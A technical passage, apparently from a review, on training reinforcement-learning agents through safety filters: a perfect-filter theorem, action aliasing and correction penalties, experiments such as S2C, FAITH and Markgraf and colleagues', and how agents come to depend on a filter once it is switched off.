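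TD3 and SAC differentiate a critic instead. In the filtered environment, the critic estimates the value of proposed actions, so it has to fit $q_\Phi(s,a) = q(s,\Phi(s,a))$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $q_\Phi$ with respect to the proposed action is the gradient of $q$ multiplied by the filter's Jacobian. A critic that fits the data well therefore reproduces the Jacobian's effect without the learner having the filter's code.

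Treating the correction as part of the environment means the learner needs more data, because trials are noisy and a fitted slope can be wrong even where the fitted values are nearly right. Where the filter maps a range of proposals to one action, the true slope is zero, so any slope in the critic is fitting error. The next section discusses this case, called action aliasing.

### The perfect-filter theorem

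Oh and colleagues base their guarantee for perfect filters on a strict notion of a safe action. Avoiding immediate failure isn't enough.

Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a staircase and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs 1 metre to stop. At 0.8 metres from the top step it hasn't fallen, but it will. Oh and colleagues discard all such states and call what remains $\Omega^*$, the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the system forever without failure. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in $\Omega^*$. The two conditions on a perfect filter then read, at every state in $\Omega^*$:

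$$\Phi(s,a)\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)\ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \Phi(s,a)=a\ \text{ for every } a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

Neither condition requires the replacement to be a good action for the task. The theorem makes three claims:

- *Safe learning.* Whatever the learner proposes, at any stage of training, the system stays in $\Omega^*$.
- *Convergence.* An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
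- *Optimality.* If a policy's return in the filtered world is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible there, then the policy and filter together come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original world.

Safe learning follows by induction, because each executed action leads only to states in $\Omega^*$, where the filter works again. Convergence follows because the filtered world is itself an MDP with bounded rewards. For optimality, Oh and colleagues compare the best value available from a state in the two worlds, given any estimate $V$ of what later states are worth:

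$$\sup_{a}\Big\{r(s,\Phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\} \;=\; \sup_{u\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{r(s,u)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\}.$$

On the left, the learner may propose any action and the filter corrects it if it is unsafe. On the right, there is no filter and only safe actions are available. The two sides are equal because the filter never outputs an unsafe action and leaves safe ones unchanged, so its possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Discounting ensures that only one value function satisfies this equation at every state, so the best achievable value is the same in both worlds. By construction, the learner's return in the filtered world is also the return that the executed actions earn in the original one.

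This also addresses Gros and colleagues' worry that the nearest safe action may be a poor one. In the wheel example, a learner that trains with the cap in place can learn that proposing $(1,1)$ works best. The filter doesn't change that proposal, so it doesn't matter how poor the replacement for $(3,3)$ was.

### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem assumes that $\Omega^*$ contains at least one state (along with some technical conditions, such as that the set is closed). This excludes any world where every action carries some chance of disaster, however small. For example, if wind gusts follow a bell curve, a gust of any strength is possible and a drone has no safe state in this sense, so the designer has to assume a maximum gust strength.

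Every training episode must start inside $\Omega^*$. A robot that is already sliding towards the stairs falls outside the theorem.

The world's behaviour and the rewards must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded. The first condition excludes motors that wear out and opponents that are also learning.

Finally, a perfect filter must exist and must stay the same throughout. This excludes filters that engineers retrain along the way, and human supervisors who tire or come to trust the robot. The filter's output may depend only on the state and the proposal, which also excludes supervisors who judge the learner's whole policy. Even when a perfect filter exists in principle, it is hard to compute. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method, dynamic programming, doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Most filters used in practice are approximations, and a later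 section covers their errors.

The convergence claim also depends on the algorithm. It relies on existing proofs, such as those for Q-learning with a lookup table, so their requirements on step sizes and exploration still apply. Deep networks are mostly trained without such a proof. The theorem also describes the limit of training, so a filter could still slow learning.

### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

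Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. Goal has 72 observed quantities and Circle has 40, far too many for an exact filter, so the researchers trained a fallback policy and used it in two approximate filters.

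The *value-based* filter checks a learned estimate of whether the situation is safe. The *rollout-based* filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts it only if the car comes almost to a standstill without a violation. The comparison methods were plain SAC, in which a violation ends the episode, and CPO, which limits the expected number of violations. Each method ran five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

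With the rollout-based filter, no run on either task had a violation. The value-based filter allowed some, though fewer than plain SAC or CPO. On Goal, the two filtered versions ended with nearly the same return, and CPO reached that level only when the researchers let it train past the budget. On Circle, the rollout-based version learned faster than the others and ended with a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unfiltered car going fast around the circle tends to hit the wall, so the filter prevents many wasted trials, whereas on Goal the shortest path is often clear anyway.

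These results support the safety claim directly but the optimality claim less so, since nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks and the comparison is only with other learners. The rollout-based filter probably isn't perfect, because it blocks any safe action from which its fallback policy fails. The violation counts also exclude the fallback policy's training, which took 2 million simulated steps, 13 to 20 times the budget for the task itself.

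### Which action to record

An environment-side learner normally stores its proposal, but the designer has other options. Suppose the robot proposes 1.6 and the filter executes 1.0. Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording the step:

| Name | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.6 | What 1.0 earned |
| Adaption penalty | 1.6 | What 1.0 earned, minus a penalty |
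| Safe action | 1.0 | What 1.0 earned |
| Both | 1.6 and 1.0, as two entries | With the penalty for 1.6, without it for 1.0 |

The naive record accurately describes the filtered decision process, and the safe-action record accurately describes the unfiltered world but can leave gaps. If the data never contain the action 1.6, the critic's rating of that action is a guess, and training relies on the guess whenever it estimates future value from an uncorrected proposal of 1.6.

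The safe-action record causes a further problem for PPO, which assumes that its own recent policy chose the stored action. Suppose the policy's proposals have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A projection to 1.0 is two standard deviations from the mean, which is unusual but plausible. A random replacement of 0.3 is more than four standard deviations away, so the policy would almost never have chosen it.

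The experiments fit this explanation. Krasowski and colleagues ran five algorithms ten times each on stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Averaged over the algorithms, storing the executed action, with or without the proposal, helped when the filter projected actions and hurt when it replaced them at random. The harm was most visible with PPO. The naive record did much worse with projection than with replacement. The penalty record gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions with either filter, and even beat the average of the unfiltered learners, so Krasowski and colleagues recommended the penalty where possible.

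This comparison is several years old, and its quadrotor has only six state variables and two controls. The theorem concerns the end of training, not how quickly a learner with 200,000 steps gets there, so the penalty's advantage over the naive record doesn't contradict it.

### Competing robots that train with the filter on

Two systems from 2026 apply the idea to much larger problems. *Turning Safety into Competence* presents S2C, which trains four-legged robots to play a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

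Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this game, because the opponent is learning too. The S2C paper proves a version for two players. At an equilibrium of the filtered game, neither player gains by switching policies. If both filters are perfect, the policies executed at that equilibrium are also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. Otherwise, a player with a better safe policy could gain by proposing the same actions in the filtered game, since the filter would let them through. The result doesn't cover opponents who are willing to play unsafely.

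S2C first trains a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then uses a version of PPO to train the players with the filters built into the simulator. The players get no description of the filter and no penalty for overrides.

The designers compared S2C with eight baselines. Four were standard ways of teaching safety and success together: ending the episode at a violation, penalising violations, CPO, and an adaptive penalty. The other four were the same policies with S2C's filter added only at deployment. Every pairing played 3,900 games. S2C won 76.5% of its games and had an Elo rating of 139. The runner-up's rating was 37, a gap that corresponds to S2C winning about 64% of the games between them. The designers also measured *exploitability*, defined here as the net win rate of the strongest opponent in the pool. It was 0.11 for S2C and between 0.54 and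 0.75 for the baselines. The pool included reckless, unfiltered players, but none trained specifically to beat S2C.

The baselines with the added filter are the most informative comparison because they use the same filter as S2C but were trained differently. The filter raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter cut the early-termination baseline's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%, while S2C won 77.5%. The designers conclude that the baselines keep proposing actions that the filter overrides, whereas S2C learned to cooperate with it. They don't report how often the filter intervened, so the evidence for cooperation comes from the win rates.

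Even with S2C's filter, about one game in ten included a violation. Against a human opponent, a real robot using S2C scored in seven of ten attacks and held the line in seven of ten defences. With the next best method, it scored in five attacks and held the line in six defences.

### Learning through a filter that is itself learning

*FAITH* applies the same setup to a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Its filter is a neural network that takes the state and the proposal and outputs the executed action $u$. The designers train the filter to minimise

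$$\lVert u-a\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big[Q_h(s,u)+\delta\big]_+,$$

where $Q_h$ is a learned estimate of the worst harm that will follow, $\delta$ is a safety margin, and $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative numbers to zero. With a large $\lambda$ the filter stays close to the proposal if that is safe and otherwise gives priority to reducing harm. It also has an answer when no safe action exists, a case the perfect-filter theorem excludes: it picks roughly the least harmful one.

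The safety term trains only the filter. The filter is a neural network, so a gradient could pass through it to the task policy, but PPO doesn't use that gradient.

In one test, a point mass has to stay between $-1$ and 1 on a line, while the reward is highest at $-2$ and 2. The reward doesn't discourage the learner from leaving this range, so safety depends entirely on the filter. From starting points where safety was possible, *FAITH* stayed safe in every episode and had an average return of $-220.6$, compared with $-219.4$ for the mathematically optimal controller. When the designers cut the maximum $\lambda$ to a quarter, almost no episodes were safe.

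They also trained the task policy without the filter in its environment. The return on the line dropped to $-230.5$, and on a version of the Circle task it fell from 19.2 to 9.0. Safety fell slightly in both tests, possibly because a policy that doesn't adapt keeps filling the training data with unsafe proposals, which makes a good filter harder to learn.

Because the filter keeps changing during training, *FAITH* breaks the theorem's assumption of a fixed world. It holds the filter fixed during each policy update, and the changes between updates seem to do little harm. Training a new policy through the finished, frozen filter gave $-221.1$ on the line and 18.5 on the Circle task, about the same as training through the changing filter. Each figure comes from three runs. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates filter training from policy training more fully. In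 each round, it trains a filter inside a learned model of the world until the filter passes a test, and only then trains the control policy through it. The new data improve the model for the next round.

The humanoid had to walk at a commanded speed without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. *FAITH* kept 99.95% of simulated episodes safe, compared with 80.4% for an unfiltered policy, and retained 97% of the unfiltered return. When the designers also pushed the robot at the start, 85.5% of episodes were safe with the filter and 21.5% without it. The return fell by about a third, because under a hard push the robot falls away from the protected area instead of keeping its balance. The reward penalizes hitting its own head and hands but has no term for the direction of a fall.

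## When the two setups learn the same thing and when they differ

If a filter has a usable derivative, the designer can either send gradients through it or leave it in the environment and let the learner discover its effect. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two options in theory and on four control tasks. How much the choice matters depends mostly on the learning algorithm, and for one common family it makes no difference.

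### One gradient, two ways to compute it

A critic in the filtered environment has to fit $q_\Phi(s,a) = q(s,\Phi(s,a))$. As the previous section noted, the chain rule gives its gradient as the gradient of $q$ multiplied by the filter's Jacobian:

$$\nabla_a\, q_\Phi(s,a) \;=\; \Big(\frac{\partial \Phi(s,a)}{\partial a}\Big)^{\!\top}\, \nabla_u\, q(s,u)\Big|_{u=\Phi(s,a)}.$$

An environment-side learner estimates the left side, while a policy-side learner computes the right side. The two sides are equal because the executed action, the next state and the reward are the same whether we count the filter as part of the policy or part of the environment.

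In the earlier worked example, the filter caps the first coordinate at 1, and an executed action $u$ has the value $-(u_1-0.5)^2-(u_2-2)^2$. The policy-side gradient at the proposal $(3, 0.5)$ is $(0,3)$. On the environment side, every proposal $a$ with a first coordinate above 1 has the value $-0.25-(a_2-2)^2$, so the gradient at $(3, 0.5)$ is also $(0,3)$.

In practice a learner has to estimate these quantities. The environment-side learner fits the whole product with one network. The policy-side learner fits only the value of executed actions and gets the Jacobian from the filter's equations, so the two make different errors.

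*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) writes out both versions, along with a mismatched one that some earlier work used as a baseline. In the mismatched version, the critic trains on executed actions, but the policy update uses the critic's slope at the proposed action. The filter never lets an action like $(3, 0.5)$ through, so the critic has no data there and its slope is a guess. The mismatch is easy to miss because the code runs without errors.

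### Where the two must agree

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value from any state is the same in both setups. For a network with fixed weights, the state determines the proposed action, the filter turns that proposal into the executed action, and the executed action determines the next state and the reward. Environment-side training treats the filter as part of the environment and policy-side training treats it as part of the policy, but the network's return is the same either way.

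The same safe policies are available in both setups, because the overseer leaves any safe proposal unchanged. The proof assumes that the safe set is convex in every state, so that each proposal has a single closest safe action.

The perfect-filter theorem compares filtered learning with the best safe policy in the original world, while this theorem compares two ways of training with the same filter. Both theorems are about optimal policies, which training rarely finds when states and actions are continuous, so Markgraf and colleagues also prove a more practical result about the individual updates.

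It covers algorithms that draw actions at random and whose critic rates only states, such as A2C (advantage actor-critic). These algorithms commonly estimate the advantage of an action from the rewards and state values that followed it:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how many steps of real experience go into the estimate before it relies on the critic.

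Neither formula includes the action. Suppose the critic's estimate for the hospital robot's current state is $-15$. The robot proposes a speed of 1.6 metres per second, but the filter reduces it to 1.0. The robot receives a reward of $-1$ for the next second, and the critic's estimate for the new state is $-13$. Without discounting, $\delta = -1 - 13 + 15 = 1$, so the step went better than expected. This result is the same whether the log records the action as 1.6 or 1.0.

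The update then multiplies the advantage by the score of the proposal. Gros and colleagues' result for random policies implies that this formula is also correct on the policy side. Both setups therefore make the same changes to the policy and the critic, so they begin the next round with the same networks and stay identical for the whole run. In the experiments, A2C's average returns under the two setups matched to the last reported digit on all four tasks.

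The equivalence requires the same initial weights and settings, and an update that uses the probability of the proposed action. A designer who records the executed action instead gets a different algorithm. Markgraf and colleagues leave PPO and SAC out of the analysis because both modify the basic policy gradient. The argument probably carries over to PPO, since its critic usually estimates the value of states only. It doesn't carry over to SAC because SAC's critic estimates the value of actions.

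### Many proposals, one executed action

The two setups learn different things when the policy is deterministic and its critic rates actions, as in TD3. This happens because of action aliasing, where the filter turns many proposed actions into the same executed action, so they all lead to the same reward and next state.

Geometry determines which proposals these are. Stand at a point $b$ on the boundary of a convex safe set. The *normal cone* at $b$ contains every direction that makes at least a right angle with the direction from $b$ to each safe action:

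$$N(b) = \{\,n : n^\top(u-b)\le 0 \ \text{ for every safe } u\,\}.$$

These are the directions that lead straight out of the set. If we start at $b$ and move any distance along one of them, $b$ remains the closest safe action. The filter therefore maps every unsafe proposal $b+\zeta n$, with $\zeta>0$, to $b$.

On a flat edge, the normal cone is a single direction. Suppose a robot has two wheels and the filter caps both speeds at 1. The proposals $(1.4, 0.5)$ and $(3, 0.5)$ both become $(1, 0.5)$, as does any other proposal with a first speed above 1 and a second speed of 0.5. At a corner, the cone is a wedge of directions. Any proposal in which both speeds exceed 1 becomes $(1,1)$, so a small change to either proposed speed doesn't change the filter's output.

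On the environment side, aliasing produces what Markgraf and colleagues call a *flat-lining critic*. The true value of a proposal is constant along the normal cone, so a perfect critic has no slope in those directions. On the policy side, the critic rates only executed actions and can have a useful slope, but the Jacobian removes the component that points out of the set. This makes the Jacobian *rank-deficient*, meaning that it loses directions. It loses one on a flat edge and more at a corner, and Gros and colleagues set it to zero wherever the limits block every direction.

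The policy-side failure has been known for longer. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, called it the zero-gradient issue and illustrated it with a network whose single output must not be negative. Projection replaces every negative output with zero, so a small change to the weights leaves the executed action at zero. When they trained a system to distribute 150 bikes among five stations, the gradient was never zero at the projection layer's output, but it was close to zero at the input for most of training, and the learner made almost no progress. They expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network's proposals are often far outside the safe set.

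### How an imperfect critic can help

The chain-rule identity implies that a perfect critic on the environment side would fail exactly as the policy-side learner does. A neural network critic makes errors, and those errors can be useful.

In the example with the first coordinate capped at 1, the part of the value that depends on that coordinate peaks when the coordinate is 0.5, drops to $-0.25$ at the cap, and stays there for every larger proposal. If proposals were spread evenly from 0 to 3, a critic that could only fit a straight line to this curve would learn a slope of about $-0.07$. At a proposal of 3, where the true slope is zero, this critic would lower the first coordinate, which is the right direction. A real network can fit the curve more closely, but it also tends to round off the sharp bend at the boundary and leave some slope outside it.

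The error can also push the proposal in the wrong direction. If the peak were at 0.9, the straight line would slope upwards and keep the proposal outside. That would do little harm here, since the filter would execute 1 instead of 0.9.

A policy-side learner doesn't get this accidental help, because its Jacobian comes from the filter's equations and is exactly zero in the blocked direction. Multiplying by that zero removes the critic's slope in that direction, whether or not the slope is correct.

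Markgraf and colleagues fixed a single state of a quadrotor task, trained a critic for it on random actions, and let a deterministic policy take 50 update steps. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the filter on the environment side, it settled on an action outside the safe set, and even after projection that action wasn't the best one. With the filter on the policy side, it made no progress in the blocked direction.

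They repeated the exercise with a state from a navigation task in which the best action was unsafe. The environment-side policy again ended outside the safe set, but directly outward from the best safe action, so the filter executed that action. The policy-side learner got stuck at a corner. Aliasing is harmless when the best safe action lies on the boundary, because the filter maps every proposal in that action's normal cone to the action itself.

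### Charging for corrections

The usual remedy on the environment side is to subtract $w\lVert a-\Phi(s,a)\rVert^2$ from the reward. Two proposals that lead to the same executed action now earn different amounts, so the critic is no longer flat. It estimates

$$q_\Phi(s,a) - q_{\text{pen}}(s,a),$$

where $q_{\text{pen}}$ is the expected discounted sum of this penalty and all later ones.

The penalty has to grow with the size of the correction. If it were fixed, proposals of 2.9 and 3 would receive the same penalty, and the slope between them would still be zero. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often did better than constant ones.

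Adding the same penalty to the reward doesn't fix policy-side training. The critic in that setup takes the executed action as its input, so it can't distinguish proposals of 2.9 and 3 that lead to the same executed action, even if their penalties differ. Any slope it learns is still multiplied by the Jacobian before it reaches the network. The penalty needs another route to the network, and there are two options.

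A *per-step distance loss* adds the penalty directly to the policy's training loss, as Walter and colleagues did in one of their repairs. This loss depends only on the correction in the current state. Its gradient vanishes at the boundary of the safe set, so it can move a proposal to the boundary but not into the interior.

Markgraf and colleagues propose a *penalty critic* instead. This is a second network that learns $q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)$ from proposals, while the main critic continues to rate executed actions. The update becomes

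$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta\big)^{\!\top}\Big(\Big(\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_u q(s,u) \;-\; \nabla_a q_{\text{pen}}(s,a)\Big)\Big].$$

The task's gradient passes through the filter and the penalty's gradient goes around it. This mirrors the penalised objective on the environment side.

Suppose the hospital robot still proposes 2 metres per second in the crowded corridor, where the filter cuts the speed to 1 and each step incurs a penalty of $w$. A per-step loss trains the robot to propose a lower speed in the corridor. It doesn't affect which way the robot turns at the junction before the corridor, because the filter corrects nothing there. The reward penalty and the penalty critic also count later penalties, so they lower the value of turning into the corridor.

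In the single-state demonstrations, the policy with the penalty critic crossed into the interior of the safe set, while the policy with the per-step loss stopped at the boundary. The first policy probably crosses because its critic is a smooth network that keeps some slope at the boundary. Looking ahead doesn't fully explain the crossing, because moving along an outward direction changes neither the executed action nor any future penalty. The exact slope of $q_{\text{pen}}$ is therefore just the slope of the current penalty, which also falls to zero at the boundary.

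Markgraf and colleagues note that the per-step loss breaks the theoretical equivalence between the setups, because it leaves the long-run penalties out of the value function. The best possible result is still the same in all these versions if the policy is deterministic and the network is flexible enough, because a policy that proposes the best safe action in every state is never corrected or penalized. The remedies therefore differ in how they value imperfect policies, and so in which policies training passes through before it reaches the best one, if it ever does.

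### Four tasks and two algorithms

The experiments used TD3 for deterministic policies and A2C for stochastic ones. Three of the tasks were much like the pendulum, quadrotor and household energy tasks in Walter and colleagues' study. In the fourth, a point robot had to navigate to a goal with at least one obstacle in the way. Markgraf and colleagues trained each version seven times and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. They had tuned all other settings for learners without a filter.

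These are TD3's average returns, where closer to zero is better. For the three remedies, the table gives the result at the best of the four weights.

| Task | Environment side | With reward penalty | Policy side | With per-step loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
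| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, the environment side did clearly better on three tasks, and the policy side did slightly better on the pendulum. The policy side's averages on the three harder tasks were poor because several runs never converged. The environment-side runs all converged, which fits the argument that errors in the critic lessen aliasing on that side only.

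Each remedy improved policy-side training on every task and largely fixed the convergence failures. In statistical tests, at least one of the two repaired versions always matched or beat environment-side training with a penalty. The penalty critic did better on the two balancing tasks and the energy task. Markgraf and colleagues argue that this is because safety and performance mostly agree in these tasks, so the learner benefits from moving into the interior. In the navigation task, the best safe action usually lies on the boundary, and the per-step loss reaches it more efficiently.

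Choosing the best of four weights after the fact favours the remedies, since the plain versions had only one try. The weight can matter a lot. On the pendulum, the environment-side return fell to $-45.5$ at a weight of 2, while the per-step loss stayed between $-8.1$ and $-8.8$ at every weight.

Fewer corrections also didn't guarantee a better policy. In the energy task, the plain environment-side learner needed about 17 corrections per episode. A penalty weight of 1 reduced that to zero, but the return dropped from $-16.1$ to $-23.1$. On both this task and the pendulum, all four penalty weights made environment-side training do worse than it did with no penalty. The best safe policy incurs no penalty, so the loss must come from how the learner trained or what its network could represent. A learner under a heavy penalty may settle on cautious proposals before it learns which bolder ones are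 safe.

A2C's random proposals partly protect it against aliasing, but only if some of them land inside the safe set. On the pendulum, plain A2C ended with a return of $-177$ and about 170 corrections per episode. The reward penalty raised the return to $-24.6$ at its best weight, but only to $-156$ at a weight of 2. The per-step loss, applied to the mean of the policy's distribution, gave returns between $-7$ and $-8$ at every weight. On the quadrotor, the penalty did better than the per-step loss, with returns of $-50.3$ and $-58.6$, compared with $-66.1$ when neither was used.

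In the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse. At penalty weights of 1 and 2, the number of corrections even rose, from 57 to 100 per episode, and the return fell from $-19.5$ to below $-50$. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing the task against the penalty when the best path runs close to the obstacles.

With A2C, the reward penalty and the penalty critic should be equivalent, because the critics again rate only states. The two setups produced identical results on three tasks and close results on the energy task.

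The policy-side versions of TD3 also took much longer to train than the plain environment-side version. Training for 10,000 steps took about 3.6 times as long in the navigation task, 5.5 to 6 times on the pendulum, 9 to 12 times on the quadrotor and just over 12 times in the energy task. The navigation filter solves a smaller problem than the others, since it only has to check whether an action lies in a given set. The other filters have to check that every state the system might reach next lies in a safe set. The reward penalty added no measurable time on the environment side.

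Markgraf and colleagues attribute the slowdown to computing the filter's derivative with cvxpylayers. The filter also runs far more often in policy-side training. Kasaura and colleagues point out that a policy-side learner solves the projection for every state in every training batch, while an environment-side learner solves it only when it acts. Faster solvers would reduce the time spent on both the derivatives and the projections.

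### Runs that never started learning

Environment-side training can fail badly too. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained SAC with a filter in the environment on CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The filter uses a Koopman model, which predicts a nonlinear system with linear equations in a larger set of variables. It changes each proposal as little as possible to keep the cart and pole within limits.

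Four of the ten runs never learned. Their returns stayed between 8 and 32, while the others reached about 136. In a stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, even where the filter changed nothing, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run. SAC draws its actions at random, but it improves the policy using the critic's slope, so random actions don't help when the critic is flat everywhere.

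So the critic's errors can widen the flat region as well as soften it. Kushwaha and Biron think it widens when aliasing covers much of the action range early in training. The critic then learns that the action makes no difference, so the policy gets no gradient, and the proposals that would expose the critic's error remain too rare to correct it.

A correction penalty fixed the problem. The penalty is the correction divided by half the width of the action range, squared, and multiplied by a weight $w$. With $w=0.3$, all four stalled runs recovered, reaching returns between 134 and 137 with no violations, and the healthy runs were unaffected. With $w=1$, one run recovered only partially. The weight was chosen on the two CartPole tasks and then used on eight others.

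In the mismatched version, the critic trains on executed actions, but the policy update queries it at proposals. This version gave the same results on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, making the cart follow a moving target, one of five runs stalled at a return of 31 and violated a limit in 92% of its episodes, even with the penalty in place. None of the five runs with a critic trained on proposals did so.

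That version doesn't differentiate the filter, but it has to solve a projection for every action in the critic's training targets, which alone made training about six times slower. This suggests that much of the extra time in policy-side training goes into finding safe actions rather than computing derivatives.

### Changing the update or the filter

Lin and colleagues avoided the zero gradient without a penalty by using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. In each state, their method projects the proposal onto the safe set and computes the critic's slope there. It then finds the safe action furthest in the direction of that slope, moves the projected action part of the way towards it, and trains the network to output the resulting point.

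In the worked example, suppose both coordinates must also be at least 0 and the second at most 3. The projected action is $(1, 0.5)$ and the slope there is $(-1, 3)$, so the most promising safe action is $(0, 3)$. A tenth of the way towards it is $(0.9, 0.75)$. The network currently outputs $(3, 0.5)$, so training moves its first coordinate down towards 0.9. The Jacobian would have removed the gradient in that direction, but this method never needs the filter's derivative. Lin and colleagues prove that the policy never gets worse and that the steps shrink to zero when the number of states is finite and the policy is stored as a table.

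In Lin and colleagues' experiments, with five runs per method, the gains were large. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on total power, their method reached an average return of 6,513, compared with 1,399 for training through a projection layer and 3,065 for a correction penalty. But both alternatives used the mismatched critic, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge when explaining why they learned slowly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the method beats properly built environment-side training.

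Kasaura and colleagues filled this gap two years later. They trained TD3 and SAC on simulated robots under several kinds of limits, and included a version that used proposals for both the critic and the policy update. This simple version performed about as well as the specialised algorithms, and differentiable projection layers didn't outperform it. Markgraf and colleagues' results for the plain versions are consistent with this.

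The same benchmark tested filters that don't pick the closest safe action. One, $\alpha$-projection, moves an unsafe proposal in a straight line towards a central point until it reaches the safe set. The Jacobian still loses the direction along that line, but two unsafe proposals with the same closest safe action now usually lead to different executed actions. Another, *radial squashing*, compresses all proposals towards the centre, much like the hyperbolic ray mask described earlier, and its Jacobian loses no direction. Both were competitive with the existing algorithms and took less time to run. A learner can adapt its proposals to whatever map the filter uses, so picking the closest safe action has no special advantage during training.

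The choice of map matters more if the policy trained without the filter. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, keep the projection but measure distance differently, so that a change counts for more in directions where the critic's value falls steeply. In the example of the robot with an overheating left motor, ordinary projection turned $(3,3)$ into $(1,3)$. The weighted projection gives $(1,1)$, the best safe action. Lin and Xu prove that the weighted projection always gives the best safe action when the value is a concave quadratic function of the action, and they bound the loss when it is only approximately quadratic. The weighting doesn't remove aliasing, though. The proposals $(2,2)$ and $(5,5)$ also become $(1,1)$, so a learner that trained through this filter would still have a direction in which changing its proposal made no difference.

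## What happens when the corrector is withdrawn

A learner that is not penalised for corrections can exploit its filter by proposing unsafe actions and collecting the reward for safe behaviour after the filter corrects them. The problem appears only if somebody switches the filter off and the unsafe proposals reach the motors uncorrected.

### The capped-speed calculation

Suppose the hospital robot's reward each second is its speed, and the filter caps that speed at 1. Proposing a speed of $a$ then earns $\min(a,1)$. Every proposal of 1 or more earns the maximum, so a learner that proposes 3 and one that proposes 1 are both optimal. When the cap is removed, the first drives at 3 and the second at 1.

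Exploration makes the problem worse, because a learner that explores gains by aiming far above the cap. If its proposals vary around a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, half of them fall below the cap and the average executed speed is 0.88. If the mean is 3, almost none fall below the cap and the average is 1.

Now subtract a correction penalty with weight $w$:

$$r(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \le 1,\\ 1 - w(a-1)^2 & \text{if } a > 1.\end{cases}$$

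The reward rises up to the cap and falls beyond it, so the best proposal is 1 for any positive $w$. Proposing 3 now earns only $1-4w$.

A learner that explores can't hit 1 every time, so its best mean has to balance two errors. Raising the mean slightly gains speed on the proposals below the cap and adds to the penalty on those above it. The two effects cancel when

$$P(a<1) = 2w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a-1,\,0)\big].$$

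For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a mean of 1, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is about $0.8\,w\sigma$. If $w\sigma$ is above roughly 0.63, overshooting does more harm than undershooting and the best mean is below 1. If it is smaller, the best mean is above 1. With $\sigma=0.3$, the best mean is 0.77 for a weight of 10 and 1.20 for a weight of 0.5.

Many systems drop the noise at deployment and execute the mean, as *CBF-RL* does. Without the filter, the heavily penalised robot would then drive at 0.77, which is safe but slower than necessary. The lightly penalised one would drive at 1.20 and break the limit. So a learner trained with a penalty can still need its filter.

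All of this holds whether the filter is part of the policy or the environment, because a proposal gets the same reward either way. The only difference is that policy-side training needs a separate way to pass the penalty to the network (see the previous section).

### Testing with the corrector on and off

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, with ten random seeds per setting, and tested them with and without a corrector. In their docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The corrector enforces a speed limit that drops as the spacecraft gets closer. If a simulation shows that the proposed thrust would leave no safe way out, a backup controller takes over.

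These are the success rates for agents trained with PPO and this corrector:

| Task | Penalty for corrections | Corrector on | Corrector off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The penalty reduced dependence in two dimensions without removing it. It was also small, at 0.001 per corrected step against a reward of 1 for docking. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so a spacecraft corrected at every step would have lost at most 1 in total. Hamilton and colleagues left larger penalties for later work. They also found that whether agents with identical settings became dependent varied with the random seed, and that PPO produced dependence more often than SAC.

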